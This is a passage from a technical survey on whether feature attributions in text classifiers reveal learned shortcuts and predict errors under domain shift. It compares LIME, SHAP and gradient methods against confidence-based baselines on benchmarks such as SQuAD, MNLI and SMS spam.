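| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

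A word's gradient has one number for each number in the word's vector, showing how strongly the output responds to small changes in that number. Scoring words by the magnitude of their gradients found nearly every shortcut in BERT, whereas averaging the numbers in each gradient missed more than half of them. Multiplying the gradient by the word vector worked well for the LSTM but badly for BERT. No method was best for both models, so a developer can't choose one by its general reputation.

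LIME nearly always found a single-word shortcut but often missed part of a two-word one. On IMDB, increasing the number of altered reviews from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision on ordered word pairs in BERT from 0.44 to 0.70, but a further increase to 3,000 brought only a small gain.

A precision of about 0.5 on two-word shortcuts can mean that the method ranked one word near the top and the other far down. With gradient length on the LSTM, a reader of the Wikipedia comments would have had to go 26 words down the ranking, on average, to see both words of a shortcut in context.

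The table's results for integrated gradients use a masked text as the starting point. When the method started from word vectors of zero instead, its precision for single words in BERT on SST-2 was 0.29. Bihani and Rayz started from zero vectors when they counted shortcuts, which is another reason to doubt their reliability paradox.

The methods also disagree on natural text. Bastings and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence in which "eastwood" ranks first in importance by gradient length, last by LIME and gradient × input, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the classifier relies on directors' names could find support for either answer, depending on the method.

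The planted shortcuts were easier to learn than most natural ones because they determined the label every time. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment once, with English texts and two classes. Their ranking of the methods may not apply to a later model or to a shortcut that matches the label only 95% of the time.

### Attributions to cues that a classifier doesn't use

A useful attribution method should rank a shortcut highly when the classifier relies on it and lower when it doesn't. Bastings and colleagues' protocol tests only the first condition. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested both in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), but only on images. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background added to one class. A network counted as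 relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared each network's attributions with a map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 on normal networks. The attributions therefore pointed to the tag almost as strongly when the network didn't use it. The difference was clearer on the hand X-rays, where scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones.

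Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, suggest a reason for such false alarms. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions:

- a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- the same watermark on half of each;
- no watermark.

The networks trained under the first condition had learned a shortcut. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

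Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, to test images with and without the watermark. The watermark's area typically received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent, whichever training condition the network came from. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's importance, while its role in training, as a clue to the class or as a mark equally common in both classes, explained at most 3%.

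They conclude that attributions depend far more on visual salience, such as brightness or sharp edges, than on how much a feature reveals about the label. In another test they reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The pictures were unchanged and the networks were about as accurate as before, but under several methods the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area. A second study, which changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, supported the same conclusion.

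The attributions may still have been faithful. A network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one, and a network trained on balanced data may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. In both cases the watermark affects the computation without being a shortcut. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which don't show whether the watermark pushed the prediction towards "dog" or "cat". Still, the result shows that a large attribution alone is weak evidence that the classifier learned to link the cue to the label.

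How far this applies to text is uncertain. The study used images, one type of network and the methods' default settings, and it didn't include LIME. Words have no brightness, and LIME deletes words rather than multiplying gradients by input values. Gradient × input and integrated gradients do multiply by the numbers in a word's vector, so the scale of those numbers could have an effect similar to that of brightness. However, several methods failed to rank Bastings and colleagues' invented words highly in BERT, even though those words were very conspicuous.

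The closest test on text comes from Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. If neither the models nor the attribution methods were biased, the item rated most important would have been equally likely to appear in any position, but this wasn't true for any of the six methods they tested, which included LIME and SHAP. On sequences of full stops and commas, for example, plain gradients on ModernBERT gave much more weight to the beginning of the text, while integrated gradients gave more weight to full stops than to commas.

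Some of these preferences may come from the models, since a network trained on random labels still responds more to some inputs than to others. Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on the same models, and found that the one that differed most from the rest was also the most biased. A punctuation mark or an opening word could thus rank highly for reasons unrelated to the label and mislead someone looking for shortcuts. A developer can check for this by running the same attribution method on a classifier trained without the suspected cue.

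### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. These were the median ratings:

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
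|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a network responds to a concept that the developer names in advance, such as stripes. Only participants who saw these scores and had received the warning rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for finding an unknown shortcut.

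The ratings are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. Without a warning, pixel attributions lowered the median rating for the shortcut model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4, so they made people more cautious about the model that warranted it. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who is unsure about a classifier may still release it.

Ribeiro and colleagues had obtained a much better result with a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 machine-learning researchers and students mentioned the background as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned it and 3 trusted the classifier. Nobody had told them about the snow, but it covered a large part of the picture, the participants were experts, and nearly half had already suspected it. The study also had no control group that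 looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as detection, because an explanation can contain a trace of the shortcut that people don't notice.

### A text experiment with confidence as a baseline

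Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, compared attributions with confidence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa models that performed similarly on familiar text but differently on a new domain. They tried to predict which of two models would do better on the new domain, using ten examples from it.

The new domains were designed to make shortcuts fail. HANS contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence repeats part of the first but doesn't follow from it, which misleads a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment. PAWS contains pairs of questions that differ by swapped words, such as whether a good person becomes bad and whether a bad person becomes good, which misleads a model that treats shared words as a sign of the same meaning. For each domain, Singhal and colleagues chose a number to represent a suspected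 shortcut, such as the average attribution of the swapped words, and ranked the models by it.

| New domain | Accuracy on ten labelled examples | Average confidence | Attribution of suspected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 88.7% | 9.2% | 91.4% |
| HANS, shared word sequences | 90.6% | 40.4% | 91.3% |
| HANS, shared clauses | 81.6% | 52.8% | 87.1% |

The figures are the share of comparisons in which each method picked the better model, so guessing would give about 50%. Confidence did no better than guessing. On PAWS the more confident model was nearly always the worse one, probably because models that rely on shared words assign high confidence to their wrong answers. Picking the less confident model would have worked there, but a developer could not have known that beforehand.

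The attribution figures come from the measure that worked best on each domain. The other measures Singhal and colleagues tried did much worse, at 57–76% on PAWS. Even the best ones beat a count of correct answers on ten labelled examples by only one to six points. When the models had different architectures, the measures not designed for a particular domain picked the better model in 69–83% of comparisons, against 61% for accuracy on ten examples. But a measure often ranked the same model higher in nearly every sample, and sometimes that model was the worse one. With only three pairs of models per domain, a measure could also have scored well by chance. The experiment ranks whole models, so it doesn't show whether attributions can identify individual errors.

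### When an attribution is evidence about a model's reasons

An attribution is evidence of a shortcut only if it is faithful, and agreement between methods isn't enough to establish that. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with direct interventions on internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model, in a sentiment task. The attribution methods agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but agreed poorly with the measured effects. They detected added sentiment with an AUROC of 0.79 and removed sentiment with an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to guessing. Because the study tested internal features, these figures don't apply directly to words.

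A better check is to edit the text. If the director's name has a large attribution, replacing it with another name should change the score by a similar amount. The check has to use the classifier that will be deployed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models on cases where they predicted the same label, mostly on tabular data rather than text. The correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons, and in more than 60% on one dataset with 856 word features. Both rankings in such a pair can be accurate, because different models can reach the same label in different ways.

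Word attributions can reveal a shortcut only if the cue is also visible as words. The methods Adebayo and colleagues tested did poorly at revealing a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Text has similar cues, such as the length of a review or the overlap between two sentences. A list of influential words may include the words two sentences share, but the reader has to work out that the classifier is relying on their repetition.

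*UNMASK* avoids this limit by not using attributions. A language model reads training examples and writes possible shortcuts as small programs, which can describe overlap as well as single words. After a statistical filter, another language model edits the pattern out of real texts while preserving the correct label, to test whether the edit affects the classifier's probability. On MNLI, this confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa. RoBERTa didn't rely on the contradiction cues that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data. The method can still miss shortcuts that the language model doesn't generate.

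Finally, a person or an automatic check must be able to recognise the cue as wrong. The crowd workers could do this from common knowledge, but an automatic check needs a standard, such as each class's normal vocabulary.

Even a faithful attribution to a visible cue may not show whether relying on that cue is a problem. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The rating is evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so a reader could reasonably accept it as a sound reason for the prediction. Relying on it becomes a problem if the classifier has learned little else and its developers plan to use it on reviews without ratings.

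## Predicting errors from attributions when the domain changes

Confidence usually becomes less reliable under domain shift, so an explanation can add more information. Ye and Durrett compared error detectors with and without attributions. The attributions helped considerably when a misleading sentence had been deliberately added to the text, but only slightly in other cases.

### Why confidence weakens

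Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained an LSTM on ten of the 20 Newsgroups classes. It labelled 95.5% of new posts from those groups correctly. They then gave it posts from the other ten groups, which it couldn't get right because it had no labels for them. Ideally, it would have spread its probabilities more evenly over the classes. Only an ensemble, which combined the outputs of ten separately trained networks, was consistently more uncertain about these posts. Temperature scaling made little difference. Across all their experiments, which also covered images and advertising data, better calibration on the original test set usually didn't carry over to shifted data.

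Domain shift harms the ranking of predictions most when familiar and unfamiliar texts are mixed. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and other question-answering datasets. At a softmax confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 45% of its answers to the other questions. If half the questions with that score came from each source, about 62.5% of the answers would be right, so the score would look almost perfectly calibrated. This is a case of grouping loss, and no confidence threshold can separate the two groups.

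When all the questions came from one source, MaxProb ranked the answers about as well as a trained error detector. On the mixtures, the model could answer 56.1% of the questions at 80% accuracy with the detector, compared with 48.2% with MaxProb and 74.9% with a perfect ranking. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Its inputs were the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Without the passage length, the model could answer only 51.7% of the questions, partly because passage lengths differ greatly between the datasets. An error detector can therefore beat MaxProb without using explanations, which is why Ye and Durrett needed a comparison with BowProp, their detector with word properties but no attributions.

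### From attributions to an error detector

Ye and Durrett assume that the user can query a classifier but not retrain it, and has a few hundred labelled texts from the new domain. For pairs of sentences, their method works as follows:

1. It runs LIME or SHAP on the prediction, using about 512 altered versions of each pair. These versions replace words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them.
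2. It records each word's properties: its part of speech, which sentence it is in, and whether it also occurs in the other sentence.
3. It adds up the attributions of all the words that share a property or a combination of properties.
4. It trains a random forest on these sums, the word properties and the classifier's probabilities to predict whether the classifier was right.

The forest's output then replaces the classifier's confidence score. In symbols, the feature for property $v$ is

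$$F(v,x,\phi) = \sum_{i\,:\,v \in V(x_i)} \phi_i$$

where $V(x_i)$ is the set of properties of word $x_i$ and $\phi_i$ is its attribution.

Suppose a classifier reads "Maria hired Paul" and predicts that "Paul hired Maria" follows from it. In the second sentence, LIME gives "Paul" an attribution of 0.10, "hired" 0.25 and "Maria" 0.15. The two names are proper nouns that occur in both sentences, so the feature for repeated proper nouns in the second sentence is $0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25$.

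BowProp uses the same formula with every attribution set to a constant. With a constant of 1, the feature is the number of repeated proper nouns, which is 2. It would also be 2 for "Maria married Paul" and "Paul married Maria", where the second sentence does follow from the first. All the other word properties also match, so BowProp can distinguish the pairs only by the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier had based its prediction for the second pair mainly on "married", the names' attributions might add up to only 0.08. A detector could then learn from labelled examples that predictions based on repeated names are often wrong. If the classifier had relied on the names equally in both cases, the attributions wouldn't help either.

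Adding up attributions also loses information. Two words with attributions of 0.3 and −0.3 give the same sum as two words the classifier ignored.

### Results on sentence classification

Ye and Durrett applied a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI to two other tasks. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases. They treated "entailment" as yes and the other two MNLI classes as no. The classifier was 87.7% accurate on MNLI but no better than guessing on QNLI. On MRPC, it was less accurate than always giving the more common answer.

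They trained each detector on 500 labelled pairs and averaged the results over 20 random selections. LimeCal and ShapCal are the versions that use LIME and SHAP attributions.

| Method | QNLI accuracy | QNLI AUC | MRPC accuracy | MRPC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 50.5% | 41.2 | 57.0% | 50.0 |
| Detector with class probabilities | 56.7% | 59.5 | 71.5% | 77.9 |
| BowProp | 74.0% | 82.0 | 71.8% | 79.3 |
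| ShapCal | 74.2% | 81.9 | 73.5% | 80.7 |
| LimeCal | 75.0% | 82.6 | 73.6% | 81.0 |

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the detector correctly judged whether the classifier was right. Guessing would give an AUC of 50, so MaxProb did no better than guessing on MRPC and worse on QNLI.

LimeCal is far more accurate than MaxProb, but most of the improvement doesn't come from the attributions. On QNLI, LimeCal's accuracy was 24.5 points higher than MaxProb's, and BowProp alone gained 23.5 points. On MRPC, LimeCal gained 16.6 points, and training a detector on the separate class probabilities accounted for 14.5 of them. The attributions added 1.0 point over BowProp on QNLI and 1.8 on MRPC, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.3 across the random selections. SHAP added only 0.2 points on QNLI.

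For 1,000 sentence pairs, LIME yields 10 to 18 additional correct judgements but requires about 512,000 extra runs of the classifier. The extra runs might be worthwhile if errors are very expensive, but a user could instead spend the money on labelling more texts.

These detectors may also have learned the new task instead of when to trust the classifier. When there are only two possible labels, knowing that the classifier is wrong reveals the correct label. A detector could use the number of nouns a question shares with a sentence to predict whether the sentence contains the answer, then compare that prediction with the classifier's. Counts of repeated nouns were among the most important features on QNLI, although an attribution feature ranked first.

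Anyone with access to the model could get higher accuracy by training it on the same labels. Ye and Durrett trained the MNLI classifier further on the 500 pairs, and it reached 80.7% on QNLI and 79.1% on MRPC. A RoBERTa model that had never seen MNLI did slightly better, at 81.2% and 79.8%. Reversing the original classifier's answers whenever LimeCal judged them wrong would give only 75.0% and 73.6%.

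*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the MRPC experiment with a BERT classifier and found even smaller gains. Accuracy was 67.3% with constant attributions and 67.4% with SHAP attributions based on 2,000 altered texts. It reached 68.0% with attributions from a second BERT model trained to predict them directly from the text.

Unstable attributions may be part of the reason. On MNLI, SHAP's rankings from 200 altered texts had a correlation of only 0.35 with a more stable reference, and using 2,000 raised it only to 0.60. The second BERT model's correlation was lower, at 0.42, yet its attributions gave the best detector. Either consistency matters more than accuracy here, or a difference of 0.6 points is too small to interpret.

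### Why planted distractors are easier to detect

Ye and Durrett's largest gain was in question answering. They trained RoBERTa on SQuAD and applied it to three other datasets. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a distractor sentence that resembles the question but contains a false answer. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with web passages, and many HotpotQA questions require several steps of reasoning.

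They ranked the questions by each detector's score and plotted the F1 score of the answers against coverage. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. The table gives the area under this curve. Even a perfect detector can't reach 100, because ranking doesn't correct the model's wrong answers.

| New dataset | MaxProb | BowProp | LimeCal | Gain from attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
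| Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 6.4 ± 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 |

RoBERTa's confidence barely helped identify which of its answers were correct when the passages contained distractors. Its F1 score was 68.0 over all the adversarial questions and only 72.4 over the quarter on which it was most confident. The score was 92.3 over the quarter that LimeCal ranked highest, about the same as RoBERTa's average on ordinary SQuAD questions, and 82.9 over the quarter that BowProp ranked highest.

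Suppose the question is "Where was Maria Lopez born?" and the distractor is "Mario Lund was born in Oslo." A model that mainly matches the word "born" may answer "Oslo", while one that uses the name is more likely to find the right sentence. BowProp can't distinguish these cases because the question has the same number of proper nouns in both, but the sum of the proper nouns' attributions can reveal the difference. This sum was the most important feature in LimeCal on adversarial SQuAD.

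The distractors cause many similar errors, and the part-of-speech sums happen to capture what those errors have in common. Errors on TriviaQA and HotpotQA probably have more varied causes. For example, a model can attend to the right name and still fail to combine two facts. On both datasets, the model's top probability was the most important feature.

LIME did slightly better than SHAP on all three datasets. Ye and Durrett suggest that this is because SHAP gives high weight to altered texts with very few words left, and a question reduced to a word or two may not mean anything.

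### How much depends on labels from the new domain

LimeCal's lead over BowProp was larger with 100 labels than with 500 on only one of the five datasets, MRPC. With 100 labelled MRPC pairs, BowProp's AUC was 69.4, below the 73.7 of the detector that used only class probabilities. BowProp had 104 features and too few examples to learn from, but LimeCal reached 76.1 with 206 features. Its lead of 6.7 points shrank to 1.7 with 500 pairs. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the lead was the same with 100 labels as with 500. With 100 labels on TriviaQA, however, BowProp fell below MaxProb, while LimeCal stayed half a point above it. With more labels, the lead grew on QNLI and grew most on adversarial SQuAD, from 3.7 points to 6.5.

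Ye and Durrett also tested detectors on a dataset that had supplied none of their labels:

| Tested on | MaxProb | LimeCal, labels from the same dataset | LimeCal, labels from the other realistic dataset | LimeCal, labels from adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 71.4 |

A detector trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA kept roughly half of its advantage over MaxProb when tested on the other. A detector trained on distractors did worse than MaxProb on both datasets, so it had learned to detect only errors caused by distractors. Ye and Durrett found no sign that detectors transferred between QNLI and MRPC.

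Varshney and colleagues trained error detectors that used no attributions and had no labels from the new domain, only texts like the classifier's training data. On other domains, the detectors had a negligible advantage over MaxProb. On adversarial sentence pairs, they made the area under the risk–coverage curve 1.27 points worse.

Attributions did better in a mixed-source test like that of Kamath and colleagues. Ye and Durrett trained detectors on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 from one other dataset, then tested them on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and a third dataset. LimeCal had the largest area in every combination. It led BowProp by 0.5 to 2.9 points when the third dataset was TriviaQA or HotpotQA, and by 5.6 or 6.6 points when it was adversarial SQuAD. The detectors tested on adversarial SQuAD had seen no distractors in training, but the SQuAD labels were still relevant because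 the adversarial passages are SQuAD passages with one sentence added.

In question answering too, retraining the model is often a better use of labels if the user can do it. After further training on the same 500 questions, RoBERTa with plain MaxProb reached 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above LimeCal. LimeCal did better only on TriviaQA, by 78.7 to 77.6. The comparison favours retraining because the area also rises when the model answers more questions correctly, but users who want useful answers benefit from that too. Kamath and colleagues likewise found that retraining beat an error detector when they had examples from the new domain.

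### Better training data can replace much of the gain

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, tested whether better training data would make a model's errors easier to predict. They used large language models to write counterfactual examples, altered versions of SQuAD questions with new passages and answers. They added these to the training data of a small RoBERTa model, then trained error detectors on 500 labelled examples from each of six other datasets. One detector used only the model's confidence, and another used SHAP attributions summed by word property.

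The table gives the AUC for the original model and for one trained with examples from the language model Flan-UL2.

| New dataset | Original, confidence | Original, SHAP | Extra data, confidence | Extra data, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 68.5 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
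| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 72.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

On every dataset except adversarial SQuAD, the improved model with confidence alone did better than the original model with SHAP. The extra data also reduced SHAP's gain on TriviaQA from 13.5 points to 2.1 and made SHAP slightly worse than confidence on HotpotQA. The improved model also answered more questions correctly, which may partly explain its higher scores.

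The table has no equivalent of BowProp, so we can't tell from it how much of SHAP's gain came from the attributions. Sachdeva and colleagues also tried four other attribution methods, all based on attention or gradients. With the original model, all five methods were within 1.6 points of one another on every dataset except adversarial SQuAD, where SHAP led by about six. Because the methods calculate attributions very differently, their similar results suggest that much of the gain came from something the detectors shared, such as the word properties.

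They also objected that Ye and Durrett's features lose the words' meaning, since a sum over proper nouns doesn't record which names the model used. They therefore took the most important words in the passage and the answer, averaged the model's internal representations of them, and gave the result to the detector. With the Flan-UL2 model and SHAP, this raised the AUC by no more than 0.1 on five of the six datasets. The exception was again adversarial SQuAD, with its planted distractors, where the AUC rose from 85.4 to 88.4.

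### Using attributions during training

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, used attributions to change the confidence score itself. They reasoned that a classifier with no strong evidence for any label shouldn't be confident or give any word a high attribution. Their method, CME, adds a penalty during training when a wrongly classified example has larger attributions and higher confidence than a correctly classified one. CME needs no extra computation after training.

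CME calculates attributions from the model's attention weights and gradients. It multiplies the overall size of an example's attributions by the confidence:

$$t(x) = \lVert a(x) \rVert_2 \cdot c(x)$$

For each wrong example $x_i$ and correct example $x_j$ in a training batch, the penalty is

$$\Psi_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; t(x_i) - t(x_j)\bigr)^2$$

If the misclassified example has attributions of size 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, its product is 0.54. If the correctly classified example has 0.5 and 0.8, its product is 0.40, and the penalty is the squared difference, $0.14^2$, or about 0.02. There is no penalty if the correctly classified example has the larger product.

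Li and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each model on a second dataset for the same task. For example, they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. CME barely changed accuracy on the test sets. The table gives BERT's ECE, in percentage points, on the shifted datasets.

| Shifted dataset | Ordinary training | CME | Ordinary, temperature scaling | CME, temperature scaling |
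|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 7.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| TPPDB (paraphrases) | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| HellaSWAG (commonsense reasoning) | 12.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 | 2.1 |

CME alone worked well on MNLI but left most of the error on the other two datasets. Combining it with temperature scaling worked much better than either method alone. It's unclear why a single temperature removed nearly all of CME's error on HellaSWAG but none of the error from ordinary training. If the temperature came from labelled HellaSWAG examples, this gain would also depend on labels from the new domain.

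Xin and colleagues had already used a similar penalty based on confidence alone. The main results for CME don't include that penalty as a baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the attributions were necessary. These results also cover only calibration, not ranking.

### Newer language models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison between BowProp and LimeCal on a text classifier from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiments use attributions to predict errors in other tasks.

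*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) studied a language model that made predictions from tables of clinical data. The model gave a confidence of 0.937 for every patient, although only 68.3% of its predictions were correct. Like Flat's constant score, this confidence was easy to improve on because it could not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. An error detector that compared the language model's attributions with those of a separate model for tabular data reached an AUROC of 0.71. The detector judged whether the language model was right with 77% accuracy, while always assuming it was right would have given 68.3%. Much of the new information may have come from the second model, since disagreement between two models' predictions can be a sign of error even without attributions.

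In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) predicted errors in individual reasoning steps by Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced parts of the network with substitutes that do nearly the same computation using a small number of interpretable features. For each step, they traced how these features influenced one another and the output. They then trained a classifier on numbers summarising the resulting graph, such as its density and the strength of its main features.

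| Task | AUROC, MaxProb | AUROC, best other baseline | AUROC, attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The labels alone don't explain these gains, since simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states reached only about 0.54 on arithmetic and 0.56 on GSM8K.

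The gain over the best baseline was smallest on GSM8K, the only task with realistic problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct steps in the artificial tasks follow very similar paths through the network, so errors stand out in a consistent way. The contrast between adversarial SQuAD and the more realistic datasets is similar. They also found that the signs of an error differed greatly between kinds of task, and they consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking.

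## Attribution profiles as an error detector for spam and phishing

Ye and Durrett's error detectors were trained on answers from the new domain that had been labelled right or wrong. X-MAP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in February 2026 for spam and phishing filters, mainly needs examples that the classifier gets right. It records which groups of words usually lead to a correct "spam" or "legitimate" label, then measures how far the attributions for a new message differ from that pattern.

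### From word attributions to a divergence

X-MAP works in four steps:

1. It calculates a SHAP value for each word in each message.
2. It groups words that tend to influence the classifier together into topics, using non-negative matrix factorisation.
3. It averages the topic weights of reliably classified messages, with one profile for spam or phishing and another for legitimate messages.
4. It measures the distance between a new message's topic weights and these profiles. A large distance suggests an error.

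Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from a table $V$ with a row for each message and a column for each word. It looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to $V$:

$$V \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ lists how much each word contributes to one topic, and each row of $W$ lists one message's topic weights. Suppose a prize topic consists of 0.6 "prize" and 0.4 "claim". If a message has attributions of 0.30 for "prize" and 0.20 for "claim", its weight on that topic is 0.5. The method doesn't accept negative numbers, so the signs of the SHAP values need separate treatment first.

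The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of shares that each add up to 1. If $p_k$ is topic $k$'s share in the profile, $q_k$ its share in the new message and $m_k$ the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac12\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac12\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The result is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no topic in common.

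Suppose the profile for correctly identified spam is 0.7 prizes, 0.2 phone numbers and 0.1 everyday conversation. The classifier labels a new message as spam, but the message's shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The averages are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first sum is

$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.565 + 0 - 0.2 = 0.365$$

The second sum has the same terms in reverse order, so the divergence is also 0.365. A message with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a divergence of only 0.01. X-MAP would treat the first message's "spam" label as much more doubtful, and a person could see that the classifier had relied mainly on everyday conversation.

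Turning the weights into shares discards their overall size. Topic weights of 4 and 1 give the same shares as weights of 0.4 and 0.1, although a message with the larger weights probably has a much higher confidence score. The divergence therefore measures something that confidence doesn't, so the two could work well together.

The divergence is likely to be misleading for two kinds of message. A legitimate message about a school raffle may contain "prize" and "claim", so a wrong "spam" label would fit the spam profile and X-MAP would miss the error. A new type of spam about parcel deliveries may get the right label for unusual reasons, and X-MAP would then reject a correct prediction.

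### Results by predicted label

Zhang and colleagues tested X-MAP on SMS and phishing datasets. Misclassified messages had at least twice the divergence of correctly classified ones, and sometimes ten times as much. These ratios don't show how much the two groups overlap, so the AUROC is more informative.

On SMS spam, Zhang and colleagues tested three classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and Naïve Bayes, which combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. They evaluated messages labelled spam separately from those labelled legitimate. X-MAP's clearest gain over scores based on the classifier's output was on logistic regression's spam predictions, where its AUROC was 0.976. Its lowest false-rejection rate on positive predictions, the share of correct labels rejected when catching 95% of the wrong ones, was 8.9%.

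Evaluating each label separately makes the test stricter, because a detector can't raise its score just by learning that one label is less reliable than the other.

On messages labelled legitimate, Zhang and colleagues report that output scores tend to identify errors better than X-MAP. One likely reason is that spam draws on a few recurring themes while ordinary messages can be about anything, so an unusual topic is weaker evidence of an error. X-MAP's clearest advantage is therefore in finding legitimate messages that were labelled spam, which the user may never see. Confidence remains the better guide to scams that reach the inbox because they were labelled legitimate.

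The comparison with output scores also doesn't establish that the attributions caused the gain. For logistic regression on independent word features, the SHAP value of word $i$ for the logit is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the word's weight in the classifier, $x_i$ its value in the message and $\bar{x}_i$ its average value. If "prize" has a weight of 2 and occurs in 10% of messages, it gets $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ in every message that contains it. The attributions are thus word counts that have been shifted and reweighted. A message with unusual words will usually have unusual attributions too, so a divergence calculated from the word counts alone might detect many of the same errors. That control would do for X-MAP what BowProp did for Ye and Durrett's detector.

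### Why output scores agree when there are two classes

The output-based detectors in the comparison include DOCTOR, ODIN and REL-U. With two classes, these detectors and softmax confidence all use almost the same information, so beating all of them is not much stronger evidence than beating softmax confidence alone. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) points out that the larger of two probabilities determines the other, whereas with more classes the remaining probability can be divided in different ways.

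Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, introduced REL-U, which learns from past errors which pairs of classes a model tends to confuse. Its score is

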